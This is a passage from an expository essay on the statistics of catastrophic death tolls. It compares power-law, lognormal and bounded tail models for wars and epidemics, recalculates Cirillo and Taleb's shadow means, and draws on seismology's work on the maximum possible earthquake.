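Maximum likelihood finds the best curve within a family, but it doesn't test whether the family is right. The main alternative to a power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A lognormal can look nearly straight on a log-log plot over a wide range of sizes, but it curves gradually downwards. Its mean is always finite, even without an upper bound.

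Clauset and colleagues set out a widely used procedure for testing a power law.

1. For each possible threshold, fit a simple Pareto tail and measure the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves. Keep the threshold with the smallest gap.
2. Generate about 2,500 artificial data sets from the fitted model, refit each one in the same way, and count how many have a larger gap than the real data. Reject the power law if that proportion, the p-value, is 0.1 or less.
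3. If the power law survives, compare it with rivals such as the lognormal. A likelihood ratio test measures how much more probable the data are under one model than under the other, and whether the difference could easily be due to chance.

The last step is necessary because a small sample can pass the second step even if it doesn't come from a power law. In their trials with 100 observations or fewer, lognormal and exponential data usually passed.

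They applied the procedure to 115 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants of the warring countries. The power law describes the largest 70 wars, with an alpha of about 0.7, and the p-value of 0.20 is too high to reject it. The test firmly excludes an exponential tail. The lognormal fits slightly better than the power law, but the difference is well within what chance could produce. They rate the support for a power law as "moderate". They could exclude the lognormal in only one of their 24 data sets, which range from solar flares to book sales.

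Corral used similar methods on Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics. A lognormal cut off below 1,000 deaths fits the whole list, with a p-value of 0.94. A simple Pareto fits only the 43 epidemics above about 33,000 deaths, with an alpha of 0.34 and a p-value of 0.20. Comparing these p-values is unfair to the Pareto, because Corral uses the lowest threshold at which its p-value passes 0.20, which almost guarantees a value close to that. When the two distributions are compared directly, the lognormal does not fit significantly better than the power law for the 21 largest epidemics, those above roughly 360,000 deaths, but it does once smaller epidemics are included.

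Corral also generated artificial lists of 72 epidemics from the fitted lognormal and repeated Cirillo and Taleb's checks on them. The mean excess plots rose and the maximum-to-sum ratios stayed above zero, much as they do for the real list. These checks therefore cannot show that the epidemic tail is a power law.

Corral also argues from the drift in the estimate of alpha, which rises from 0.34 at a threshold of 33,000 to 0.45 at 360,000 and passes 1 at the highest thresholds. The estimate should stay constant for a simple Pareto and keep rising for a lognormal. But a generalized Pareto tail also produces some drift. In Cirillo and Taleb's fit, the slope on a log-log plot steepens from 0.17 at the threshold to 0.62 far above it, so only estimates well above 0.62 conflict with their model. When alpha is calculated from the epidemic list, it passes 1 only when five or fewer epidemics remain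 above the threshold, and its standard error is then at least 45 per cent of the estimate.

Corral's direct comparison is also limited because it tests the lognormal against a simple Pareto, while Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto, which has a second parameter and bends near the threshold. When the lognormal and the generalized Pareto are both fitted to the 25 largest epidemics, the recorded tolls are only about 1.3 times as probable under the lognormal, so the two fit about equally well. The next table shows how many of those 25 epidemics would be expected above various sizes under each model, using the published parameters.

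| Deaths above | Recorded | Generalized Pareto | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 21 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| 5 million | 8 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| 50 million | 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The generalized Pareto and lognormal models differ by less than the scatter in the record for epidemics of up to 50 million deaths. At 1 billion deaths, which no recorded epidemic approaches, an event is 1.7 times as likely under the generalized Pareto as under the lognormal. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, concludes that 72 epidemics are too few to choose between models that differ mainly at such sizes, and that any average computed from one of them depends largely on which model is chosen.

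Knowledge of how epidemics spread might settle whether the tail follows a power law, which the statistics cannot. Corral doubts the statistical evidence but gives a theoretical reason to expect a power law. In a simple model of contagion where each case infects exactly one other person on average, outbreak sizes have a power-law tail with an alpha of 0.5. Real epidemics may tend towards this rate of infection because fast-growing outbreaks provoke countermeasures that slow them down. An alpha of 0.5 corresponds to an xi of 2, which is within one standard error of the fitted 1.62. Corral acknowledges that the model is highly idealised, and different patterns of contagion would change the exponent.

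The average would also be hard to estimate with a lognormal. The 18 epidemics with at least a million deaths killed about 19 million people each on average, but the fitted lognormal gives an expected toll of more than 100 million for epidemics above that threshold. This expected toll is finite, but more than half of it comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive. A lognormal with a tail this heavy therefore needs an upper bound almost as much as a power law does.

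## Adding an upper bound and computing the average

In extreme value theory, power-law tails belong to the Fréchet class, which excludes any quantity with a finite maximum, however heavy its tail looks in the data. Cirillo and Taleb therefore fit the power law to the unbounded quantity, Z, and convert the result back into deaths.

### The log transformation

The log transformation is

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L)).

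The fraction is the share of the distance from L to H that lies above Y. When Y = L, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is zero, and Z equals L. As Y approaches H, the fraction falls towards zero and Z grows without limit. Z always increases with Y, so each value of Y corresponds to exactly one value of Z. Cirillo and Taleb call Z the dual variable.

Far below the bound, the transformation changes almost nothing. For small x, −ln(1 − x) is close to x + x²/2, so when L is tiny compared with H,

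Z ≈ Y + Y² / (2H).

The next table shows how the gap between Z and Y grows as Y nears the bound. The last two columns use the war record's bound of 7.2 billion.

| Y as a share of H | Z as a share of H | Z divided by Y | Y in deaths | Z in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005% | 1.005 | 72 million | 72.4 million |
| 10% | 10.5% | 1.05 | 720 million | 759 million |
| 50% | 69% | 1.39 | 3.6 billion | 5.0 billion |
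| 90% | 230% | 2.56 | 6.5 billion | 16.6 billion |
| 99% | 461% | 4.65 | 7.1 billion | 33.2 billion |

The rescaled toll of the Second World War rises from 228 million to 232 million, and that of the Three Kingdoms wars, the largest in the record, from 1.35 billion to 1.50 billion. Shifts this small barely affect the fitted xi. The choice of L in the transformation matters even less, because setting it to zero instead of 145,000 would change each Z by less than two deaths.

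The analyst fixes L and H beforehand, so the transformation contains nothing to estimate. This makes the fitting simple. If g is the density of Z, the density of Y is

f(y) = g(z) × H / (H − y).

The likelihood is the product of these densities over all the events. The factors H / (H − y) don't depend on xi or sigma, so the values of xi and sigma that maximise the likelihood for Z also maximise it for Y. An analyst can therefore fit a generalized Pareto distribution to Z with standard software and use the resulting xi and sigma for the bounded tolls.

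The fit does assume that Z has a power-law tail all the way to infinity, which the record cannot confirm.

### From the fitted tail to the mean

Solving the transformation for Y gives

Y = H − (H − L) × e^(−(Z − L)/H).

Each time Z increases by H, the distance to the bound shrinks to 37 per cent of what it was. A war with 7.2 billion deaths on the unbounded scale has about 4.6 billion on the bounded scale, and a war with 14.4 billion has about 6.2 billion.

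The chance that Y exceeds y equals the chance that Z exceeds the corresponding z. Putting z − L = H × ln((H − L)/(H − y)) into the generalized Pareto formula gives, for events above the threshold,

P(Y > y) = (1 + (xi × H / sigma) × ln((H − L)/(H − y)))^(−1/xi).

The mean of Y is L plus the area under this curve between L and H. The area is easier to calculate on the unbounded scale. Let w be the excess of Z over L. A small step dw on that scale corresponds to a step of ((H − L)/H) × e^(−w/H) × dw in Y, so

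mean of Y = L + ((H − L)/H) × ∫ e^(−w/H) × (1 + xi × w / sigma)^(−1/xi) dw,

where w runs from zero to infinity. The second factor in the integral is the survival function of the unbounded fit, and if xi is 1 or more, the area under it alone is infinite. The first factor makes the area finite. It is 0.99 when w is 1 per cent of H, 0.37 when w equals H, and less than 0.01 when w is five times H.

The final step is a change of variable. Let s = alpha × sigma / H and t = s + w/H. Then 1 + xi × w / sigma equals t/s, and the mean becomes

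mean of Y = L + (H − L) × e^s × s^alpha × Γ(1 − alpha, s).

This is the shadow mean, the average toll of events above the threshold L. To get an average for the whole record, an analyst weights the shadow mean by the share of events above L and the sample mean of the smaller events by the remaining share.

The last term, Γ(1 − alpha, s), is the upper incomplete gamma function. NIST DLMF's *Definitions and Basic Properties*, part of an online handbook of mathematical functions, defines Γ(a, s) as the area under the curve t^(a − 1) × e^(−t) to the right of s. The ordinary gamma function, Γ(a), is the whole area under the same curve from zero. Some software returns the ratio Γ(a, s)/Γ(a), which has to be multiplied by Γ(a) before it goes into the formula.

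The formula also works when alpha is above 1. In that case, the result approaches L + sigma / (1 − xi), the ordinary mean of the unbounded tail, as H grows.

### What the mean depends on

For wars and epidemics, s is tiny and alpha is well below 1. The incomplete gamma function is then close to the full one, and the formula simplifies to

mean of Y ≈ (alpha × sigma)^alpha × H^(1 − alpha) × Γ(1 − alpha).

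The mean grows with the bound, but less than proportionally. With an alpha of 0.63, doubling H multiplies the mean by 2^0.37, or about 1.29, and doubling sigma multiplies it by 2^0.63, or about 1.55. The threshold has no direct effect in this approximation, but raising it increases sigma and therefore the mean.

Alpha has the strongest influence because it appears in both exponents, and the two quantities raised to those exponents differ greatly in size. In the war fit, H is about 23,000 times alpha × sigma. Lowering alpha by 0.05 with the other inputs fixed raises the war estimate by about 40 per cent.

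The approximation fails as alpha approaches 1 because Γ(1 − alpha) goes to infinity while the true mean stays finite. The full formula does not have this problem.

### The average war above the threshold

The calculation for wars uses an xi of 1.5915, a sigma of 496,668, a threshold of 145,000 and an upper bound of 7.2 billion.

1. Alpha is 1/1.5915, or 0.6283.
2. Alpha × sigma is 312,075, and dividing by H gives an s of 0.0000433.
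3. s^alpha is 0.001813, and e^s is almost exactly 1.
4. Γ(1 − alpha, s) is 2.328. The full gamma function is 2.392, so cutting off the area below s removes less than 3 per cent.
5. Multiplying 7.2 billion by 0.001813 and 2.328 gives 30.4 million, and adding L gives 30.5 million.

The average war above the threshold therefore kills about 30.5 million people, scaled to a world population of 7.2 billion. The short approximation gives 31.2 million. The shadow mean printed in the war paper is 36.9 million, higher than either calculation. The sample mean of the same wars is 17.7 million.

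Most of the 30.5 million comes from wars that are very rare under the fitted tail.

| Rescaled deaths | Share of wars above the threshold | Share of the shadow mean |
|---|---|---|
| 145,000 to 1 million | 56% | 1% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 32% | 3% |
| 10 million to 100 million | 9% | 8% |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 2% | 20% |
| Over 1 billion | 0.6% | 67% |

Most of the shadow mean is an extrapolation, because wars larger than the Three Kingdoms wars account for 63 per cent of it. Under the fit, these wars make up about one in 200 of those above the threshold and have an average toll of about 4 billion.

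The standard deviation follows from the same integral. Let m(s) stand for e^s × s^alpha × Γ(1 − alpha, s). The variance of Y is then

(H − L)² × (2 × m(s) − m(2s) − m(s)²).

For wars this gives a standard deviation of about 318 million, more than ten times the mean. If the fitted tail is right, the plain average of about 330 wars has a standard error of about 17.5 million, almost as large as the sample mean. Cirillo and Taleb warn that the standard deviation is unreliable with tails this heavy, even though the bound makes it finite.

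### Quantiles and expected shortfall

Planners often need more than an average. They may ask what size only one event in a hundred exceeds, and how bad the events beyond that size are on average. A quantile answers the first question. For the toll that a share p of the events above the threshold stays below, first find the excess on the unbounded scale,

w = (sigma / xi) × ((1 − p)^(−xi) − 1),

and then convert it back to deaths:

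Y = H − (H − L) × e^(−w/H).

Expected shortfall answers the second question. Chen and Wang point out that it can be infinite for infinite-mean losses, which makes it hard to interpret as a capital reserve. With the bound it is always finite, and there is no need for a new derivation. Because a higher threshold changes only sigma, the formula for the mean applies again with a higher level, v, in place of L:

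expected shortfall above v = v + (H − v) × e^r × r^alpha × Γ(1 − alpha, r),

where r = s + ln((H − L)/(H − v)).

For example, this gives an average of about 49 million deaths for wars above 500,000 deaths, compared with 30.5 million for wars above 145,000. The next table gives both measures at higher levels.

| Share of wars above the level | Level without a bound | Level with the bound | Average toll beyond the bounded level |
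|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12.0 million | 12.0 million | 292 million |
| 1 in 100 | 475 million | 460 million | 2.3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18.6 billion | 6.7 billion | 7.1 billion |

The bound hardly affects the first two levels, but it prevents the third from exceeding the world's population. Expected shortfall depends on the bound even at the 1-in-10 level, because the average includes all the larger wars.

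Some of these formulas are misprinted in the papers. Taleb and Cirillo's paper and the war paper both have z instead of z − L in the density of Z. With the war parameters, the printed density integrates to 0.79 instead of 1. The bank paper omits an exponent in its expected shortfall formula, and Corral found a misprint in the published formula for the average epidemic.

### Why not simply cut the tail off?

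Two simpler ways to add a bound are hard truncation and capping, which counts every event beyond H as exactly H. Taleb and Cirillo prefer the log transformation for three main reasons.

One reason Taleb and Cirillo do not use a truncated Pareto distribution is that they want to model only the tail. A truncated Pareto describes all the data with one curve, so if only the largest events follow a power law, the analyst needs a mixture of models. Taleb and Cirillo also mention power laws that fade exponentially at large sizes, but analysts cannot apply the standard extreme value methods directly to these.

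Another reason to use the log transformation is that it leaves the original fit intact. In 2014 Beirlant and colleagues proposed a way to apply extreme value theory to truncated tails, but their transformation contains alpha, so the analyst has to estimate alpha again by maximum likelihood.

Taleb and Cirillo's third reason is smoothness. Hard truncation makes the density drop abruptly to zero at H, and they argue that risk measures become unstable near such a jump. They compare this with the history of finance, where Louis Bachelier's early model of share prices used a normal distribution, which allows negative prices. Analysts could have truncated that distribution at zero, but the standard model uses logarithms of prices instead.

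These reasons are mostly about making the calculation easier and more stable. They are not evidence about how likely a war is to kill half or nine tenths of humanity. Corral calls the transformation "ad hoc and unphysical".

For a distant bound and an alpha below 1, hard truncation gives a lower mean than Taleb and Cirillo's method, because it replaces Γ(1 − alpha) in the short approximation with alpha / (1 − alpha), which is always smaller. In the war case the factors are 2.39 and 1.69, and hard truncation gives a mean of about 21 million instead of 30.5 million. This contradicts Taleb and Cirillo's further statement that truncation gives a higher mean, especially when alpha is below 1.

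Other researchers have used logarithms to handle infinite means without adding a bound. The logarithm of a Pareto variable has an exponential tail and therefore a finite mean. Cai, Chavez-Demoulin and Guillou (2017), in *Modified marginal expected shortfall under asymptotic dependence*, estimate the average of one quantity when a related quantity is extreme. They log-transform a variable with an infinite mean and illustrate the method with tsunami data. In their simulations, the estimator had lower bias and error than the plain empirical one wherever both could be used. But log transformations, as Cirillo and Taleb say, thin the tail without limiting the number of victims.

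Cirillo and Taleb tested their method on the truncated losses, which have a known mean of 5,940. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the sample of 1,000 whose plain average was 3,516, and got an alpha of 0.82 and a shadow mean of 5,922. The close match was partly luck. With the exact alpha of 0.8 and the corresponding sigma of 125, the formula gives about 6,880, which is 16 per cent too high, because the losses came from a truncated distribution, not the one the log transformation assumes. The fitted alpha was slightly too high, which happened to offset this error. If the fitted xi had been one standard error higher, the shadow mean would have been about 8,500.

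## How the choice of bound and tail shape changes the answer

The log transformation, hard truncation and capping are three ways to end a power-law tail at H. They give almost the same probabilities for disasters of the size on record, but different probabilities for the very rare ones that would kill a large part of humanity, and therefore different means.

### Three endings for the same tail

Take a simple Pareto tail with alpha below 1 and a bound H far above the threshold L. Without the bound, an event would exceed H with probability (L/H)^alpha. Multiplying this probability by H gives a quantity that appears in the mean under all three endings:

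c = L^alpha × H^(1 − alpha).

Under capping, the mean is L plus the area under the survival function from L to H. When H is far above L, the mean is close to c / (1 − alpha).

Capping counts the events beyond H as exactly H, so they contribute H × (L/H)^alpha to this mean, which is c itself. Hard truncation removes them and leaves

c / (1 − alpha) − c = c × alpha / (1 − alpha).

Spreading the removed probability over the other events barely changes this result.

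The log transformation multiplies the survival function by e^(−w/H), where w is the excess over L on the unbounded scale. Far above L, the survival function is close to L^alpha × w^(−alpha), so the mean is approximately

L^alpha × ∫ w^(−alpha) × e^(−w/H) dw = c × Γ(1 − alpha).

For a generalized Pareto tail, alpha × sigma replaces L in the formula for c. The table's third column uses the alpha from the epidemic fit, and its last two columns use the full war fit with a bound of 7.2 billion.

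| Ending | Mean divided by c | Value at alpha = 0.617 | Average war above the threshold | Share of that average from wars killing over half of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard truncation | alpha / (1 − alpha) | 1.61 | 21.4 million | 23% |
| Log transformation | Γ(1 − alpha) | 2.32 | 30.5 million | 44% |
| Capping | 1 / (1 − alpha) | 2.61 | 34.4 million | 52% |

The order is the same for every alpha between 0 and 1, because Γ(1 − alpha) equals Γ(2 − alpha) / (1 − alpha), and Γ(2 − alpha) is larger than alpha and smaller than 1. Taleb and Cirillo therefore have the first two in the wrong order throughout this range. Γ(2 − alpha) also never falls below about 0.886, so the log transformation gives at least about 89 per cent of the capped mean. Its effect on the average is much closer to that of capping than to that of truncation.

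Another option is an exponential taper, which makes large events gradually rarer without ruling out any size. Multiplying the survival function by e^(−w/H) gives almost exactly the same mean as the log transformation, because both means come from the same integral. Multiplying the density by e^(−x/H) instead gives a lower mean, about alpha × Γ(1 − alpha) × c, or 1.43 × c at an alpha of 0.617. Both methods are exponential tapers, but their means differ by a factor of 1.6.

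### Where the log transformation puts the largest events

Corral objects that the density of Y under the log transformation goes to infinity at H. Converting the density of Z into that of Y multiplies it by H / (H − y), which grows without limit as y approaches H, and the density of Z falls too slowly to offset this growth.

In the war fit, the probability density falls until about 5.8 billion deaths (80 per cent of humanity), then rises to 3.6 times that minimum at 99 per cent. About one in 440 wars above the threshold would kill more than half of humanity. Of those, 47 per cent would kill more than 90 per cent of humanity, and 30 per cent would kill more than 99 per cent.

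The pile-up arises because the transformation fits every value of the unbounded variable above H into the narrow space just below H. Corral approximates the transformation by capping and concludes that the truncation is "not smooth at all". In extreme value theory, a hard-truncated tail has an xi of −1 at its endpoint, whereas the log transformation corresponds to an xi of minus infinity, which the standard theory does not cover.

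Taleb and Cirillo chose the transformation because it is smooth and works with standard methods, so the 44 per cent in the table results from a choice made for mathematical convenience. A density that rises towards H could make sense if disasters that killed most of humanity usually went on to kill nearly everyone, but Taleb and Cirillo do not argue this. Corral's criticism is persuasive on this point.

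### Corral's range of means

Corral also calculated the average epidemic above 200,000 deaths under eleven models with the same alpha and a bound of 8 billion. One group generalises the log transformation by applying it to powers of the tolls:

z^k = L^k − (H^k − L^k) × ln(1 − (x^k − L^k) / (H^k − L^k)).

Setting k to 1 gives Cirillo and Taleb's version. Another group tapers the density exponentially beyond a chosen scale. Corral reports alpha as 0.62, but the exact formulas give the published means when alpha is 0.617.

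| Model | Average epidemic above 200,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| Exponential taper, scale 80 million | 2.7 million |
| Generalised log transformation, k = 0.1 | 3.9 million |
| Exponential taper, scale 800 million | 6.6 million |
| Generalised log transformation, k = 0.25 | 11.7 million |
| Exponential taper, scale 4 billion | 12.5 million |
| Exponential taper, scale 8 billion | 16.3 million |
| Hard truncation | 18.3 million |
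| Generalised log transformation, k = 0.5 | 20.7 million |
| Exponential taper, scale 16 billion | 21.4 million |
| Log transformation (k = 1) | 26.5 million |
| Capping | 29.9 million |

The average of the recorded epidemics is 14.0 million, near the middle of the range. Corral points out that even the taper with a scale of 16 billion, which allows epidemics larger than the world's population, gives a lower mean than the log transformation.

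But the elevenfold range overstates the disagreement, because the historical record is evidence against the lowest figures. With a taper at 80 million, the chance that any of 25 epidemics would reach the Black Death's 137.5 million deaths is under 2 per cent. The transformation with k = 0.1 is supposed to leave recorded tolls almost unchanged, but it turns the Black Death into an event of about 2.7 billion deaths on the unbounded scale. A tail fitted to the transformed tolls would have a lower alpha than the one Corral used, and so a higher mean. Without these two models, the means range from 6.6 to 29.9 million, a factor of about 4.5.

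These figures come from simulations, so they contain some error. In an earlier version of the comparison, in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020), Corral simulated a million epidemics and got 25.7 million for the log transformation, 3 per cent below the exact result.

### How little the record can decide

The bounded power laws start to differ noticeably at about 1 billion deaths. Corral calculates the chance that a record of N events includes at least one above a level y as

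1 − (1 − P(X > y))^N.

In a record of 72 epidemics, the chance of seeing an event as large as 1 billion deaths is about 1 per cent. A taper with a scale of 4 billion deaths starts to differ from the others at a smaller size, but the chance of seeing an event that large is only about 5 per cent.

Corral's estimate of 1 per cent is probably too low. It assumes a simple Pareto tail starting at 1,000 deaths, which predicts fewer than three epidemics above 200,000 deaths, but the list has 25. Cirillo and Taleb's generalized Pareto fit to those 25 gives about a 25 per cent chance that at least one would exceed 1 billion deaths. Corral's main point still holds after this correction, because a single event of that size could not show which model is right.

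The war record is longer, and its rescaled tolls come closer to the bound, but it isn't enough to settle the choice either. The next table gives the number of wars expected among the roughly 330 above the threshold.

| Rescaled deaths | Recorded | Hard truncation | Log transformation | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 billion | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Over 3.6 billion | 0 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

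Even under capping, a record of this length would have a 40 per cent chance of containing no war that killed more than half of humanity. Under the log transformation, a record would have to be about 13 times as long to have ten such wars expected in it, and collecting it would require humanity to survive them all.

### Would an epidemic stop well short of the world's population?

Corral proposes a different approach, taken from statistical physics. Finite-size scaling describes how the size of a system limits the events within it. If R is the width of the region where an epidemic spreads, the density of its size has the form

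f(x) ∝ x^(−1 − alpha) × G(x / R^d).

The function G is flat for small values and falls quickly for large ones, so the power law ends at a size proportional to R^d. The mean then grows in proportion to R^(d × (1 − alpha)). The exponent d depends on how an outbreak spreads through space and need not match the growth of the population.

In percolation, a standard model of connected clusters on a flat grid, d is 1.896. A grid ten times as wide has 100 times as many sites, but its largest clusters are only about 79 times as large. The gap is far wider in a simple branching model where each case infects one other on average, because the largest outbreaks grow with the square of the number of generations while the population grows exponentially. Corral expects real epidemics to grow more slowly than the population too, and therefore calls the world population "a rather bad upper bound".

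The argument is a good reason to doubt that H should equal the world population, but it does not give a better value. Estimating d would require the location of every death, which historical records do not include. Simulations could replace the missing data only if researchers knew which simplified model shares the large-scale behaviour of real epidemics. Even an exact d would not give the current limit, because d only describes how the limit changes with R.

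The historical estimates also suggest that the limit is not a tiny fraction of the population. If the middle estimates are roughly right, the Black Death killed about 35 per cent of the people then alive, and the Plague of Justinian about 29 per cent. A planner might reasonably choose an H below the world population, but would have trouble defending one as low as 5 per cent of it.

### Is the mean still worth computing?

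Because the mean depends so much on the chosen model, Corral calls calculating it "pointless" and recommends other measures of risk. This is a strong argument against publishing a single figure as the average, but a weaker one against computing any mean at all.

With the bound H fixed at the world population, the three tail endings give averages that differ by a factor of 1.6. Switching from the log transformation to hard truncation lowers the war average by 30 per cent, about as much as raising alpha by one standard error. Statisticians normally report an uncertainty of that size rather than abandon the estimate. From a set of means, each listed with its ending and bound, a government can judge whether a plausible average is nearer to 10 million or to 10 billion, but not whether 20 million is a better figure than 30 million.

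All of these means assume that the power law continues to sizes far beyond the record. If the power law stops much earlier, as finite-size scaling suggests it might, the choice of H matters more than the choice of how the tail ends.

### How much H matters

The mean grows in proportion to H^(1 − alpha) under all three endings. The next table shows the effect of lowering H for wars, with xi and sigma held at their fitted values. Refitting would barely change them, because only the Three Kingdoms wars come close to the lowest bound.

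| Largest possible war | Hard truncation | Log transformation | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of humanity (1.44 billion) | 11.5 million | 16.5 million | 18.6 million |
| 50% (3.6 billion) | 16.4 million | 23.5 million | 26.5 million |
| 100% (7.2 billion) | 21.4 million | 30.5 million | 34.4 million |

Cutting the upper bound H to a fifth of its value roughly halves the mean. The mean differs threefold between the lowest H with hard truncation and the highest H with capping.

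A central claim of Cirillo and Taleb's work is that the sample mean understates the true mean. The recorded wars above the threshold average 17.7 million deaths. In the table, all three endings give a higher mean than that if H is the whole of humanity, but two of them give a lower mean if no war could kill more than a fifth of humanity. Whether the sample mean is too low therefore depends on the bound as well as on the fitted tail.

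The rule H^(1 − alpha) applies when an analyst changes the bound but not the tolls. It does not apply to population growth, because the analyst would also rescale the past tolls. L and sigma would then rise with H, and the mean would grow in proportion to the population.

### Estimating the bound from the data

An analyst might try to estimate the bound together with alpha. Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska derived the maximum likelihood estimates for a truncated Pareto tail in 2006. Their estimate of the bound is the largest observation (Beirlant, Fraga Alves and colleagues, 2014, *Extreme value statistics for truncated Pareto-type distributions*).

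Lowering the upper bound H spreads the same total probability over a smaller range, which makes every recorded event more probable. The likelihood therefore rises until H equals the largest recorded event, which any lower H would make impossible. For the rescaled war tolls, this gives an H of 1.35 billion, the toll of the Three Kingdoms wars. Using this estimate would mean assuming that the worst possible war has already happened.

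Beirlant and colleagues developed an estimator that can go beyond the largest observation, M. With k events above the threshold, it is equivalent to

H = L × ((1 − 1/(k + 1)) / ((L/M)^alpha − 1/(k + 1)))^(1/alpha).

The term (L/M)^alpha is the share of events that an unbounded tail would place above M. With k events, that share should be around 1/(k + 1). If it is clearly larger, the biggest events appear to be missing, and the formula gives a finite bound. If it is equal or smaller, there is no sign of a bound, and the estimated bound is infinite.

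The estimate is very sensitive to M when the two shares are close. Suppose there are 100 events and alpha is 0.617. If the largest event is 565 times the threshold, the estimated bound is three times the largest event. If the largest event is 1,490 times the threshold, the estimated bound is 41 times the largest event. If the largest event is more than about 1,770 times the threshold, there is no finite estimate.

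Beirlant and colleagues applied their method to 124 earthquakes between 1900 and 2011 that killed at least 1,000 people each, and estimated a bound of about 400,000 deaths. The truncated model fits those data well, and the estimate is stable across many thresholds. But the estimate describes where the recorded distribution bends, and a strong earthquake under a larger or more fragile city could kill more people.

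### When a bound leaves a trace

Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens (2016), in *Fitting tails affected by truncation*, distinguish rough truncation, where the bound is low enough to bend the tail within the range of the data, from light truncation, where the bound is too high to do so. They consider it "practically impossible" to tell a tail with such a high bound from one with no bound.

Their test for rough truncation estimates how many events an unbounded tail would place above the largest one on record. If that number is m, the p-value is e^(−m). In simulations with samples of 500, the test usually detected a bound that cut off the top 1 or 2.5 per cent of the original distribution, or about 5 to 12 events. Using the world population as the bound on war deaths cuts off much less of the distribution, since the unbounded fit places only about 0.6 wars out of 330 above it.

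A rough version of the test, using the parameters already fitted, confirms that neither record shows a clear bound. The unbounded war tail predicts about 1.7 wars larger than the Three Kingdoms wars, with an 18 per cent chance of seeing none. The unbounded epidemic tail predicts about one outbreak larger than the Black Death, with a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. The data are therefore compatible with many finite values of H and even with an infinite H, although H cannot actually be infinite.

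Uncertainty about truncation is also common outside the study of deadly disasters. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) notes that analysts often do not know whether truncation affects their data, and recommends judging an estimator both with and without truncation.

### What seismologists found

Seismologists have studied this problem for decades because the largest possible earthquake matters for nuclear plants and other critical sites. Earthquake energy also follows a power law. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, the number of earthquakes falls exponentially with magnitude, at a rate set by a constant b. Each unit of magnitude multiplies the energy by about 32, so the power law has an alpha of b/1.5. For Japan, b is about 0.92, so alpha is about 0.61, almost the same as for wars and epidemics.

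In *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?*, Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues (2014) examined how well an earthquake catalogue could distinguish one maximum magnitude from another. They proved that no test can do better than comparing the largest recorded earthquake with a critical value. The other earthquakes add no information once b is known, because their relative probabilities are the same whatever the maximum is.

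Holschneider and colleagues' Japanese catalogue has 180 earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 9 since 684. If there were no maximum magnitude, the chance that none of the 180 would exceed 9.0 is about 7 per cent, so they cannot give a finite upper limit at any confidence level above 93 per cent. By the same reasoning, the war record gives no finite limit above about 82 per cent confidence, and the epidemic list gives none above about 63 per cent.

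Longer records would narrow down the maximum magnitude only slowly. For eight seismic zones in and around north-western Switzerland, Holschneider and colleagues calculated that a catalogue would have to cover about 500 to 3,700 years, depending on the zone, to distinguish the lowest proposed maximum from the highest with a 5 per cent chance of error either way. They also found that using an exponential taper does not help, because the magnitude at which the taper begins is just as hard to estimate.

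A longer record can widen the range of magnitudes at which the taper might start. Corral and Serra, in *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution* (2019), found that global data from 1977 to 2017 were compatible with a taper starting anywhere between magnitude 9.1 and 10.8. The top of that range represents about 350 times as much energy as the bottom. The range will shrink to 9.1 to 9.5 if no earthquake exceeds 9.1 by 2047, but it will again have no upper limit if one reaches 9.5.

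Estimates of the maximum from catalogues have also proved too low. *Tohoku earthquake* (2011) cites a statistical estimate from 2000 that put the global maximum magnitude at about 8.3. The 2011 earthquake in Japan had a magnitude of 9.0, and so released about 11 times as much energy as one of magnitude 8.3. A 2004 estimate of 9.6 also used the total rate at which earthquakes must release strain in the Earth's crust, a physical constraint that does not depend on having already recorded the largest earthquakes.

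Some seismologists prefer to replace the maximum with a quantity the data can support. Holschneider and colleagues suggest the largest earthquake expected within a fixed period, such as the lifetime of a building. Pisarenko, Sornette and colleagues, in *New Approach to the Characterization of Mmax*, similarly propose high quantiles for a fixed period and the probability of exceeding a stated magnitude, which they found more stable than the maximum.

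### Bringing in outside knowledge

Estimates of the bound differ widely for the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands, where gas extraction causes small earthquakes. From the 200 largest earthquakes between 2003 and 2015, Beirlant and colleagues estimated a maximum magnitude of about 3.75. The data show a bend, and two versions of their method gave nearly the same answer. But a group of experts who met in 2022 considered maximum magnitudes from 4.0 to 6.5, all above this estimate.

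*Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues, 2019), a later study of the same field, added upper confidence limits to such estimates. Yue, Tawn and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating experts' belief in upper tail inference*, consider the confidence intervals from methods of this kind "unrealistically narrow". They instead fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a finite endpoint when xi is negative, to 989 Groningen earthquakes. Without expert knowledge, the plausible endpoints extended far beyond the experts' highest value. Both methods are reasonable, but by the experts' standards the first gave too narrow a range and the second too wide a range, even though the second used about three times as many events as the war tail contains.

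Yue and colleagues then penalised any fitted endpoint that exceeded the experts' range. In simulations, the typical error in the endpoint was 1.05 magnitude units without the penalty and 0.67 with a light one. A penalty ten times as heavy increased the error to 1.15 because it pushed the endpoint too low. A truncated exponential model had the largest error, at 1.84.

Their distinction between a ceiling and an endpoint also applies to wars. The world population is certainly a ceiling, but Cirillo and Taleb use it as the endpoint, H. An analyst unsure of the endpoint could average over a range. If every H between 20 and 100 per cent of humanity is equally likely, the log transformation gives an average of about 25 million deaths per war, compared with 30.5 million when H is the whole population. Raising the lower end of the range to 50 per cent gives about 27 million.

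## Recalculating the published averages for wars and epidemics

The shadow mean depends on only four numbers (L, H, xi and sigma), so a reader can check a published average against the parameters printed with it. For wars, the printed parameters give 30.5 million deaths, but Cirillo and Taleb report 36.9 million. For epidemics, the parameters give about 57 million, but the reported figure is 20.1 million. Two simple mistakes would explain most of these differences. The published figures below come from the preprints of the two papers.

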